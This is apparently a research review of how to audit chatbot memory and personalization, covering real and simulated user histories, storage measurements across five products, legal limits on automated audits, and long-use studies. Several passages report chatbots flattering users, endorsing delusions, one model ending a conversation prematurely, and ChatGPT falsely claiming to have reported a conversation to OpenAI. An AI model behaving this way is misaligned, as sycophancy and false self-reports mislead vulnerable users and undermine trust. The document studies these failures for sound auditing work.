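People also hesitate to share what their accounts contain. In a pilot, many participants dropped out when they had to upload their ChatGPT memories, so the researchers made uploading optional. Among people with saved memories, 25 of 118 (21%) shared them for no extra money, compared with 53 of 120 (44%) who were offered $0.40. Even the shared memories included detailed health histories and illegal drug use, and the researchers believe the ones people withheld were probably more sensitive. An auditor who studies emotional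 manipulation is therefore likely to miss some of the most relevant histories.

Asking a chatbot what it knows about a user is less reliable than viewing its stored memories. Of the 251 ChatGPT participants who had entered their name in the settings, ChatGPT told 97 (39%) that it did not know their name when they asked. Among the 149 who had not entered one, it produced a name for 36, and 15 of those names were wrong.

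Privacy also limits what other researchers can do with the results. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues released lists of the films and companies that chatbots recommended but withheld the full answers, because these often included personal details as reasons for a recommendation. Outside researchers therefore cannot check the answers for flattery, since they would need to read those passages to look for it.

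Taking part in a study may change how people use the product. After seeing their saved memories, 91% of ChatGPT participants planned to use the feature, but at the end of the survey only 26% chose to keep personalization on. The closing question asked whether they wanted instructions for turning it off, which may have encouraged some to do so. If many did turn it off, researchers could not treat the same people as ordinary users in a follow-up a few months later.

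Automation would reduce the work involved, but chatbot companies restrict it. *Personalization Double Binds* quotes OpenAI terms that prohibit extracting data or output automatically, and warns that such clauses may prevent researchers from examining these systems properly. Jarin and colleagues instead built up a history on their own test accounts inside an app. This approach spares real users the effort and the loss of privacy, but the histories are not genuine.

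### Access to realistic profiles

Wang, Ho and Koyejo propose that companies explain how their personalization works and give researchers anonymized user profiles, or invented profiles with the same overall distribution as real ones. Researchers could then run tests with simulated users who resemble the real population. The profiles would supply the earlier formula's histories h and weights w(h), which outsiders can now only guess.

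Testing with anonymized profiles of real users would be a large improvement on using a random stranger's conversation, but anonymization could remove the details that matter most, such as a recent divorce or an illness, because they can also identify people. An auditor who pasted a realistic profile into the model outside the app would still miss the app's instructions and its way of selecting memories, so companies would also need to let auditors load the profiles into accounts in the real product, or run the auditors' questions on the accounts of users who consent.

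Researchers already have partial access to real users' histories in Europe, where people can request their own data and donate it, as the participants in Dash and colleagues' study did. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, may soon give researchers another way to get data. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the act on August 31, 2026. The resulting duties include risk assessments, independent audits and data access, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, so as of early December 2026 researchers cannot yet rely on these duties.

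It is also unclear how much the duties will help answer this question. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe them as applying to ChatGPT's search function, whose 159.1 million users in the EU are only part of ChatGPT's total. The duties might not cover a conversation about loneliness that never triggers a web search. Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, so the decision opened no similar route to data from companion apps such as Replika.

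## Building up a history on test accounts

Auditors who cannot access real users' histories can write their own for test accounts. This gives them control, but that control is of little use unless the product handles the invented history roughly as it would a real one, and checking this takes much of the effort.

### From an invented person to a test

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot discourages lonely people from logging off. The auditor writes a persona and generates conversations in which this person reveals facts about herself while asking for ordinary help. The auditor then enters the conversations through the app and checks what the product retained. The auditor asks, "It's late, should I log off now?" only after this check.

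In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin and colleagues carried out every step but the last, because they were studying privacy. They invented two people, each with about 83 attributes in 11 categories, from diet and hobbies to bankruptcy and self-harm. A language model wrote a background paragraph for each category and turned it into conversations, playing both the user and the chatbot. Each person had roughly 13 sessions of 10 to 14 turns. The user might ask for help with an email or a budget and mention personal facts along the way. The researchers added typos and unfinished sentences to some messages. In the main version, the user never asked the chatbot to remember anything, which fits Dash and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT saves most memories unprompted.

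The conversations had to take place in the consumer products because the companies' programming interfaces do not include the long-term memory feature. An auditor can attach a separate memory system to the bare model, as Bensal and colleagues did, but that tests the separate system rather than ChatGPT's or Claude's own memory. Jarin and colleagues wrote software that controlled a web browser. They logged in to each account and passed the bot checks by hand, then the software opened chats, sent messages and recorded replies. Each website needed its own adjustments. Replika's text box rejected pasted text, for example, so the software typed one character at a time.

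Collecting the data took about 400 hours in June and July 2026, or 40 hours for each persona on each product. Very little of that time went into building histories. The researchers used 3,372 turns to tell the chatbots about the personas and 61,920 to find out what the chatbots had retained.

This imbalance could affect a later test for manipulation, because the account's history would consist mostly of questions about its own memory. An auditor could avoid this by building each history on two accounts, then asking the memory questions on one and running the test on the other. The first account would show only what the second had probably retained, since a product may save different notes from the same conversations.

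### One script, five different histories

Jarin and colleagues gave the same personas to ChatGPT, Replika, Copilot, Gemini and Claude, then deleted the chat history and left saved memory in place. To see which of the personas' attributes remained, they read the page where the product lists its memories, asked the chatbot what it remembered in general, and asked about each attribute by name. They counted an attribute as stored if it turned up at least once by any of these methods.

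| Product | Stored, by any route | On the memory page | In reply to a general question | In reply to specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
| Replika | 59.0% | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |

The same script does not build up an equal history on every product. The products also differed in the kind of information they kept. ChatGPT stored all of the personas' sensitive life events, a category that includes divorce, while Gemini stored none of them. Claude stored every financial attribute but no identifiers such as phone numbers. If an auditor told all five products about a divorce and then tested how they treat divorced users, the Gemini account might be little different from a new one.

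How the user reveals a fact also matters. In a second version, the user pasted documents with wording that can prompt a chatbot to save something. Copilot's total rose from 39.8% to 65.1% and Claude's from 31.3% to 47.0%, but Replika's fell to about 47%. An auditor could use such wording to fill an account faster, but would then be imitating a less typical user.

Unequal storage changes how an auditor should read the results. Suppose the auditor creates pairs of accounts with identical histories, except that one user in each pair mentions being lonely. Let s be the probability that the product stores the remark. Let p₁ be the rate of replies that discourage leaving when it has stored the remark, and p₀ the rate when it has not. The accounts with the remark show the behavior at a rate of s · p₁ + (1 − s) · p₀ and the others at p₀, so

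difference = s · (p₁ − p₀).

If a stored note about loneliness adds 40 points, the auditor will see a difference of about 32 points on a product that stores 80.7% of such remarks and about 13 points on one that stores 31.3%. The first product would look far more manipulative toward lonely users, although the note has the same effect on both. These differences correctly describe the average effect of mentioning loneliness. To find the effect of the note itself, the auditor has to divide each difference by a good estimate of s, the share of such remarks that the product stores.

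### What the memory page leaves out

An auditor who estimates s from the product's memory page may get too low a figure. The page would have missed about half of the attributes that Jarin and colleagues found on ChatGPT, and all of them on Gemini and Copilot. An auditor who divided the 32-point difference by 39.8% instead of 80.7% would conclude that the note adds about 81 points, twice the true effect.

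Asking the chatbot what it remembers is not a reliable substitute for checking its memory page. On ChatGPT and Claude, the general question revealed even less than the memory page did. Specific questions revealed more, but the answers were inconsistent. ChatGPT gave the right value at least once for 71% of the attributes, but only 35% of its individual answers were right, so a single "I don't know" is weak evidence that the chatbot lacks the information.

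A chatbot may also decline to reveal something it has stored. In the small audit in *Dead Men Tell No Tales*, ChatGPT refused to disclose the personal data the researchers had given it, while Replika disclosed personal and financial details. Jarin and colleagues also tried indirect and high-pressure prompts, which brought out some facts that plain questions had missed. For instance, Copilot denied having a persona's birth date but later revealed it. Gemini cited privacy or safety policy in reply to these prompts 27.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Replika. Gemini's low storage figure may therefore be partly due to refusals to answer.

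These difficulties also make null results hard to interpret. Hannak and colleagues found that a week of invented searches did not change Google's results, but they could not tell whether Google had ignored the history or had never built a profile from it. An auditor who finds no difference between aged and fresh accounts has the same problem unless the memory check is good.

### Wiped accounts

Auditors would save a lot of effort if they could clear an account's history and reuse the account with a new persona. Jarin and colleagues tested whether clearing works by deleting the chats and saved memories with the products' own controls, waiting 48 hours, and repeating the questions. The table shows how often the chatbots still gave the right value when asked about a specific attribute.

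| Product | Chats deleted, memories kept | Chats and memories deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |

Some right answers could be guesses, since attributes such as relationship status have few possible values and the researchers report no comparison with accounts that had never held the persona. But guessing is unlikely to explain why ChatGPT still mentioned one persona's ulcerative colitis and an approved work visa. Copilot's result is harder to interpret. In the version with pasted documents, deletion reduced its right answers from 33.3% to 1.9%, so deletion may have worked in those runs and failed in the other set.

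The wait may have been too short. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* reports that OpenAI typically removes deleted chats within 30 days, and that Anthropic can keep them for up to 30 days for safety and compliance. If the model can still draw on chats awaiting removal, their effect on its answers should fade within about a month. The Gemini result fits this explanation. Gemini's option for deleting memories was unavailable, so the researchers reused their procedure for deleting its chats, and after the 48-hour wait Gemini no longer gave the right answers. Some of what looked like hidden memory in the earlier tests may therefore have been old conversations that Google had not finished removing.

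An auditor should not use a wiped account as a fresh one, whatever causes the old information to persist. If ChatGPT can still draw on a quarter of an old persona's attributes after a wipe, the control accounts still have some history, and the measured effect of history will be too small. Opening a new account for each control avoids this problem, if the product's sign-up checks allow it.

### Products that drop out

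Jarin and colleagues started with nine products and ended with five. Grok's bot detection made automated conversations unreliable. Mistral's chatbot allowed about 25 messages a day on its free plan, so entering one persona's history could have taken most of a week before the researchers asked any questions. Meta AI and Perplexity both had long-term memory in early 2026 but withdrew it during the study.

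The withdrawals show that a company can change or remove the feature while researchers are aging accounts in real time, which makes months of preparation useless for the original question. The surviving sample is also not random. It leaves out Grok, whose companions have relationship levels, and it covers only free accounts, although companies such as Anthropic and Google reserve some uses of history for paying customers.

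### Terms of service and fraud law

Automation also conflicts with the companies' rules. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid access through a bot or script except with a key to its programming interface or with explicit permission. Using the programming interface wouldn't help here because it lacks consumer memory. OpenAI's terms also prohibit extracting output automatically. Jarin and colleagues say that they used one account at a time on each product and never tried to bypass rate limits or access controls. Even so, using software to type into Claude's website appears to violate Anthropic's terms. A company that noticed could close the account, and the auditor would lose its history.

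In the United States, the legal risk has shifted since Sandvig and colleagues worried about computer-crime law in 2014. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) describes how the Supreme Court narrowed that law in 2021 and how the Justice Department adopted a policy in 2022 of not charging good-faith security research. A federal court also found that the law did not cover the false identities that researchers wanted to use in audits. Morosini and colleagues rely on this litigation, but it gives less protection than they suggest, because a ruling about computer crime does not settle claims for breach of contract or fraud.

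Xiao and colleagues think researchers have overlooked the risk of being accused of fraud. Federal wire fraud requires a material deception, made with intent to defraud, that would cost the victim money or property if it succeeded. An auditor who makes no money could still be at risk, because the Supreme Court has held that confidential business information can count as property, and an audit tries to find out what a company has not disclosed. However, a federal appeals court rejected a fraud claim against undercover journalists, partly because a plan to expose bad practices is not a fraudulent scheme. Courts have also given little guidance on cases where the deceived party is a computer.

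The practical risk of a typical chatbot audit is probably small. In cases about terms of service, a company can usually recover almost no damages unless the researcher harmed its website. But a graduate student on a visa has more to lose than a tenured professor, and legal uncertainty alone can make universities and funders withdraw support. Xiao and colleagues advise researchers to consult a specialist lawyer, limit deception to what the study needs, avoid using real people's names, and pay the normal price for anything they use.

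They also warn that altered identity documents carry special legal risks. This affects audits of how chatbots treat adults, because ChatGPT may apply teen protections to a new account until its owner verifies their age. An auditor cannot safely verify their age with a document for an invented person, so they would have to use a real adult's face or papers.

### Changing one signal at a time

A history that differs in one fact is useful only if everything else stays the same. Morosini and colleagues solved a version of this problem on X. They wrote descriptions of 14 personas based on US census data and survey research about political outlooks. For each persona, they used GPT-4o to choose whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. They planned 80 accounts per persona. Twenty would match the persona, and three other groups of 20 would each differ from it in age,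 gender or location, as far as X could see or infer. The researchers changed the birth date to vary age, the display name to vary gender, and the internet address to vary location.

GPT-4o received the same description of the persona in all four groups. If X showed different posts to accounts that stated an older age, the reason had to be X's response to the stated age, since the rule that governed the user's behavior had not changed. For each persona, the researchers estimated

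effect = E[Y | changed signal, π] − E[Y | original signal, π],

where Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts, E is its average, and π is the fixed rule for behavior.

Morosini and colleagues planned to use 1,120 accounts, the number given in their abstract, but verification failures at sign-up reduced this to 826, or 74%. X also locked some accounts until the researchers confirmed an email address. The deployment lasted 24 days, with eight ten-minute sessions scheduled each day, but half of the accounts were active for 12 days or fewer, and under 10% were active for at least 21. If chatbot accounts dropped out at a similar rate, very few would reach the 90 days of use that Dash and colleagues required of their participants. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that X may treat established users differently from their new accounts.

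The design needs two changes to work on a chatbot, because the user's words are the input. On X, a persona written as a 55-year-old could run an account with a 25-year-old's birth date, since liking posts and following accounts doesn't require mentioning age. In conversation, the same persona would soon reveal its age, for example by mentioning grown-up children. The auditor has to change the fact being tested in the messages as well as in the profile, and make sure nothing else in the messages changes.

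The second difficulty is that simulated users who follow the same rule for behavior can still send different messages. If a chatbot consoles one and gives another a list of tips, their next messages will differ, and so will everything after that. *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems on 50 simulated users with identical tasks and instructions, and the conversations diverged because what each system remembered affected its replies. This divergence is a real effect of the product, but an auditor who sees a manipulative goodbye cannot tell whether a stored fact caused it or the conversation happened to turn sad.

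Writing the user's messages in advance, as Jarin and colleagues did, prevents the drift, but the messages can't respond to what the chatbot says. If the chatbot asks how the divorce is going, the next scripted message may be about a budget. A reasonable compromise is to let a simulated user respond freely while building the history, then open a new chat for the test and send every account the same scripted messages.

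Memory is harder to check after a free conversation, because the simulated user may never mention the fact being tested. When a fact was missing from memory, Ma and colleagues had a model read the conversation to find out whether the user had revealed it. If not, they checked whether the assistant had failed to raise the subject or the simulated user had been too guarded. An auditor who doesn't check the conversation could mistake a fact the user never revealed for a memory failure.

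### How simulated users differ from people

Morosini and colleagues argue that their accounts do not have to behave exactly like people, as long as their behavior is constant across the accounts being compared and realistic enough to trigger personalization. This is a good defense of a comparison between two groups of accounts, since any oddity in the persona affects both, but a weaker defense of a rate. For example, if an auditor reports that aged accounts saw manipulative goodbyes 45% of the time, that number depends on how closely the invented users resemble real ones.

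Recent comparisons have found consistent differences between simulated and real users. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,000 real conversations, in which people worked on a task with a chatbot, with conversations in which language models simulated users attempting the same tasks. Real people wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. Simulated users based on general-purpose models wrote between 309 and 2,102 words, in the same number of turns or fewer. They also revealed more about their relationships, past and plans, expressed joy more often, and praised the chatbot much more. A model trained on real users' messages wrote less than real people did, at 90 words.

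Jarin and colleagues added typos, but these address only the most superficial of these differences. Their personas revealed 83 attributes in about 13 sessions, or more than six per session. Few people reveal information about themselves at that rate, and some of the regular users in Dash and colleagues' study had no saved memories. An aged account may therefore give the product more information about its user than many real accounts do, and an audit that uses it could exaggerate the effect of history.

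Simulated users are also too easygoing. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models playing the same customers, who were dealing with an AI agent for an airline or a shop. The models tended to give all their information at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they adjusted without complaint where people would object. On an index of resemblance to human users, the best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Generally more capable models were not reliably better at imitating users, except within OpenAI's GPT series. The results may be somewhat out of date, since the tested models included GPT-5.1 but nothing from late 2026.

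The direction of the resulting error is hard to predict in a study of flattery. A persona that never complains won't prompt the product to save a note such as "prefers blunt criticism", so later replies could be more flattering than those a real user would get. But Bensal and colleagues found that when a simulated user accepted the chatbot's criticism, the resulting memory made the chatbot agree much less later. An overly agreeable persona would accept criticism more often than people do, which could make the product look less sycophantic than it is.

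*SimulatorArena* (2025), by contrast, concludes that simulated users can be an effective and cheap substitute for people in multi-turn evaluations of AI assistants. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found both similarities and significant differences between people and simulated users who talked to a system under nearly identical conditions. These results are compatible with the more pessimistic ones, because a simulated user can be good enough to show which of two assistants is more helpful with a task and still be a poor stand-in for someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year. All four studies concern conversations about tasks, so they provide little evidence about long-term relationships with a chatbot.

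### Months of use in a few days

A script entered over a few days can't reproduce the effects of an account's age, however realistic the conversations are. ChatGPT revises some notes as time passes and uses an account's age to help estimate its owner's age. Auditors can spread 13 sessions over three months with little extra labor, but they should then test the fresh and aged accounts on the same day, in case the company has updated the model.

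Changes in mood are harder to reproduce. A nurse who is miserable in March may be fine by August, and her account will contain evidence of both. The personas in these studies have fixed characteristics because a persona that changed unpredictably would spoil the comparison. An auditor could script a change in mood, but would have to guess how often real users go through such a change.

The most serious gap is that a prepared script can't reflect how a chatbot's replies affect what people choose to reveal. Someone who mentions loneliness for the first time may bring it up every night if the chatbot answers warmly, but never again if it answers with a helpline number. A script reveals the same facts on the same schedule either way, so it removes one way a manipulative product could affect its long-term users, which is to draw out confidences and later use them to keep people talking. Simulated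 users that respond freely could capture some of this, but only if they confide and hold back roughly as people do, and the comparisons by Liu and colleagues suggest that they confide too readily.

Auditors can at least compare the result with real accounts. In Dash and colleagues' study, participants with saved memories had about 32 each. In *FORGETMENOT*, ChatGPT's memory page showed about 33 of the 83 attributes. These counts look similar, but one saved memory can contain several attributes. The content was probably less similar, since many of the real entries recorded everyday preferences and goals, whereas Jarin and colleagues filled their personas' lives with illness, debt and family crises.

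## Studies and case reports of long use

Researchers need to study people who have used a chatbot for a long time to learn how months of replies change what a person confides, because scripted accounts can't show this. Evidence from such users is limited. Most long studies asked users about their experience without measuring what the chatbot did, and most published records of chatbot behavior come from people who came forward because something had gone wrong.

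### Three explanations for the same difference

Suppose a chatbot flatters new users in 20% of its replies and people who have used it for a year in 35%. The chatbot may have adapted to each user's history, so that the same message now gets a more flattering reply. Or users may have changed what they write. Someone who began by asking for recipes may now ask about a plan to quit their job, and the chatbot might flatter anybody who asked about that. The difference may also come from selection, if only certain users stayed. If the chatbot flattered half of its new users in 35% of replies and the other half in 5%, the average would be 20%. Once everyone in the second group had quit, the average would be 35%, although no user's own experience had changed.

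Each explanation requires a different correction to an audit. If the product adapts, the auditor needs accounts with a history. If users change what they write, a new account may be enough if the auditor sends the messages long-term users send. If only certain users stay, the auditor has to find out what those users were like when they started.

The explanations can also overlap, since a warm reply may lead a user to confide something that the product then stores. But users could change a great deal even if the product stored nothing. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a formal model of a chatbot biased toward messages that validate the user's stated opinions. In this model, the bias can lead even a user who weighs evidence perfectly to become confident in false beliefs.

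### A month with a study chatbot

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 US users of Replika or Character.AI about their own companions, then invited some of these users to talk to a new chatbot, Study Bot, once a week for four weeks. Study Bot ran on GPT-4.1 with brief instructions to act as a companion, and from the second week it received the person's earlier chats as context. The first session had 110 participants and the last had 84. After each session, participants rated Study Bot on 22 measures, such as attachment, and the researchers compared these ratings with participants' ratings of their own companions.

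In the second week, the gap between Study Bot and people's own companions widened significantly on 16 of the 22 measures. It then narrowed. Hwang and colleagues conclude that people can develop much the same kind of relationship with a generic chatbot within about a month, but the ratings support a weaker conclusion. On engagement, for example, Study Bot was 0.28 points behind in week 1, 0.70 in week 2 and 0.28 again in week 4, so the gap only returned to its original size. Dropout may explain part of the narrowing, if the 26 people who had left by week 4 were those who liked Study Bot least.

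The depth of people's disclosures changed more clearly. In the first week, participants rated what they told Study Bot as 0.96 points less intimate than what they told their own companions. By the fourth week, the gap had narrowed to 0.54 points, after only four conversations. This fits the explanation that users change what they write.

These results all describe users' perceptions. They don't show whether Study Bot became more flattering as its record of each person grew. Participants submitted their chats along with the questionnaires, so a later analysis could check this.

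### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up with 439 of them an average of 12 months later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using the app. People who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to have stayed (odds ratio 1.95). Using it for companionship or disclosing a lot at the start did not significantly predict who stayed.

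This is direct evidence of selection, which affects the weights w(h) in the earlier formula. Long-term users include a larger share of people who used the app heavily from the beginning than a random sample of new users would. An auditor who builds histories by imitating an average new user will therefore probably include too little use in them.

Among the 331 people who still used chatbots, the number who described at least part of their use as companionship rose from 173 to 217. More intensive use at the start predicted more companionship use and more self-disclosure a year later, even after the researchers controlled for the initial levels of both.

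Zhang and colleagues mainly studied well-being. People who remained heavily engaged reported somewhat lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person statistically accounted for most of the association. Because nobody assigned participants to use the app more or less, loneliness could have caused the heavy use. As in the study by Hwang and colleagues, users reported every measure themselves, so a Character.AI character could have become much more manipulative over the year without the survey detecting it.

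### A 300-hour conversation

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Over the next 21 days he spent about 300 hours talking to it and came to believe he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet. The New York Times obtained his full chat history and published an investigation that August, also available from DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. Brooks had no history of mental illness and had used ChatGPT for years, for needs such as recipes and advice during his divorce. He asked it more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and it reassured him each time.

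A short test would have missed most of this. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, described the early replies as mostly straightforward and accurate. The flattery began after Brooks criticized the way physics models the world, and ChatGPT called his remark "incredibly insightful". An auditor who asked about pi and stopped after four exchanges might have found no problems.

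Other behavior could appear only late in such a conversation. After Brooks realized that ChatGPT had been encouraging his delusion, it repeatedly claimed to have reported the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it could not do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found this by reading the whole transcript (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). A chatbot would have no occasion to make that claim on a new account. OpenAI responded that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the chatbot's replies to people in distress.

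An auditor who knew about Brooks's theory could still have missed the problem by presenting the theory in a new chat. When Brooks finally described it to Google's Gemini, Gemini put the chance that it was true at close to 0%. The Times journalists then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the ChatGPT conversation, each under 20 messages long, and had them write the next reply. Both went along with the delusion, whichever point in the conversation the excerpt came from.

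The comparison was not controlled, since Brooks summarized the theory for Gemini after he had begun to doubt it, while the journalists supplied his earlier, more excited messages through the programming interface. Still, it suggests that a chatbot may reject a claim in a first message but endorse it after a run of encouraging replies.

The case also can't separate the three explanations, because Brooks's messages became more grandiose while ChatGPT accumulated more of his history. Toner suggested that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats may have worsened the problem, because a new chat no longer started from nothing, but nobody has tested this by rerunning the conversation without memory. An unusually flattering update to GPT-4o can be ruled out as a cause, because OpenAI had withdrawn it about a week before Brooks asked about pi.

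### Why cases give no rate

The Times learned about Brooks from his post on Reddit. If ChatGPT had talked him out of the theory on the first evening, he would have had little reason to post. Journalists and researchers therefore learn of cases because of their outcome, and collecting more such cases cannot show how often long use leads to that outcome.

The available counts depend heavily on who collects them. Nolan cited an estimate of at least 17 reported cases in October 2025. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* cites almost 300 documented by the Human Line Project, a support organization. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 300 cases would be fewer than one per two million users. But this rate leaves out everyone who never came forward, and its denominator includes many people who have never had a long conversation with a chatbot.

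Studies of larger collections of chat logs have the same limitation, although they do measure the chatbot's behavior. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from their chatbot use. A language model labeled the messages, and on a sample its labels matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. It labeled more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic and 21.2% as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient.

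The 70% is less striking than it seems because the label includes replies that signal understanding by restating what the user wrote, and these restatements alone appeared in 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. The researchers also had no logs from long-term users who were doing well, so it isn't clear how unusual these conversations were.

The patterns within the logs are more informative. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after either side expressed such interest. The researchers point out that these messages could either prolong a conversation or result from heavy use. An auditor could test the first possibility by sending the same messages from a new account, since this reaction needs no stored history.

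### Longer conversations with the user's messages fixed

Researchers can rule out selection and changes in what users write by fixing the user's messages in advance. Any remaining effect of a longer conversation must then come from how the model responds to it.

In the simplest of these studies, Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues repeated each of 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green", 50 times within a single conversation (described in Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*). ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed 3 of the statements the first time and 18 the fiftieth time. Across all 50 repetitions, the seven models tested affirmed false statements at rates ranging from 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3% for ChatGPT 3.5. All seven models are now old, and few people would repeat one sentence 50 times.

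In a follow-up experiment more relevant to audits, the researchers took the replies in which a model had affirmed a false statement and gave them to the same model in a new conversation. Most models corrected their own errors. A test in a new conversation can therefore show that a model is able to reject a false claim, but not that it will keep doing so under pressure.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used more realistic material from the logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions. They gave newer models part of a real conversation, ending with a user message, and had them write the next reply. They then returned to the original transcript for the next message, so the new models' replies never influenced what the user wrote. When they included 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate at which the models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0%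 to 41.1%.

Some of that increase may have occurred because the longer condition included only messages with at least 350 others before them, and such messages may come from more severe cases. In another analysis, which controlled for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behavior, each additional 100 messages raised delusional behavior, such as endorsing the user's delusion, by about 4 percentage points but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

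*DelusionEval* also shows how easily a replay can exaggerate progress. The original chatbots showed delusional behavior in 86.2% of the scored replies, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. But the researchers had chosen these conversations because they contained such behavior. When GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, answered the same messages again, its rate was 50.3%. The drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is a fairer measure of the improvement, which is still large.

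### When a longer history makes replies safer

*"AI Psychosis" in Context* tested five models with the same simulated conversation, in which the user comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. According to 404 Media, the researchers compared the models' replies at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116 turns. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to get worse as the history grew, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly. Testing only the first message would therefore have underestimated how much these models differ for someone deep in a delusion.

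In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) held a conversation with each of 15 models, sending the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated user who slowly develops psychosis. Four trained psychology students rated whether each reply treated the messages as signs of a mental health problem. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

| Model | First day it recognized a possible mental health problem | First day it advised stepping away from the chatbot |
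|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | Never |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | Never |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never |

In a test of only the first two days, all 15 models would have looked the same. A one-week test would have found recognition in only four, while 11 had shown it by day 30. However, Sterna and colleagues consider Claude Haiku 4.5's response premature, because it treated the user as ill and tried to end the conversation when there was still little sign of illness.

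The experiment doesn't show how much the accumulated history contributed, because the user's messages also became more alarming. GPT-4o may have recognized the problem on day 22 because of the previous 21 days or because that day's message was disturbing in itself. Sending the day-22 message in a new chat would have helped tell these explanations apart. Each model went through the script only once, so some of the differences in timing may be due to chance.

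### One long conversation or many short ones

All these experiments used a single continuous conversation. Many long-term users instead have a series of shorter conversations that the product links through memory. Even in the logs of the 19 people who reported harm, the median conversation had only 14 messages. The average was about 82, so a few very long conversations made up much of the text.

Within a single conversation, the model normally receives its own earlier replies, which may be a large part of the problem. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modeled how people and chatbots influence each other's delusional statements and found that the strongest influence sustaining them was the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages. In a new chat, most of those replies are gone. The memory system determines what remains, and it may keep the user's belief but drop the chatbot's objections,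 as Bensal and colleagues found.

Starting a new chat should therefore reduce one cause of entrenched agreement, and Adler recommends that companies encourage users to do so. But it won't help much if the product carries the delusion into the new chat, and some users carry it over themselves. One of the 19 had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into many new conversations.

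Long-term users describe chatbot memory as both helpful and intrusive. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of virtual characters and AI companions, some of whom had used such products for years. Several valued being remembered. But one was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked whether she was okay, because she had felt low two days earlier. Another couldn't get a companion to stop bringing up a painful experience. These accounts suggest that products adapt to long-term users, but 14 interviews can't show how often the results are harmful.

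### What OpenAI has acknowledged and changed

OpenAI updated GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw the update three days later because the updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists better use of memory among several changes that may together have caused the problem. The company had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

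That distinction fits the experiments described earlier, including those of Jain and colleagues, in which the effect of a user's history varied greatly between models. OpenAI's failure to catch the problem also suggests that testing on long-used accounts is of little help if the auditor measures the wrong thing. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of real users. Those users presumably had genuine histories, but OpenAI measured whether they liked the replies, and people often like flattery.

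OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but give a harmful answer many messages later. According to The Decoder, OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in long and difficult conversations. That figure depends heavily on which conversations OpenAI chose to test.

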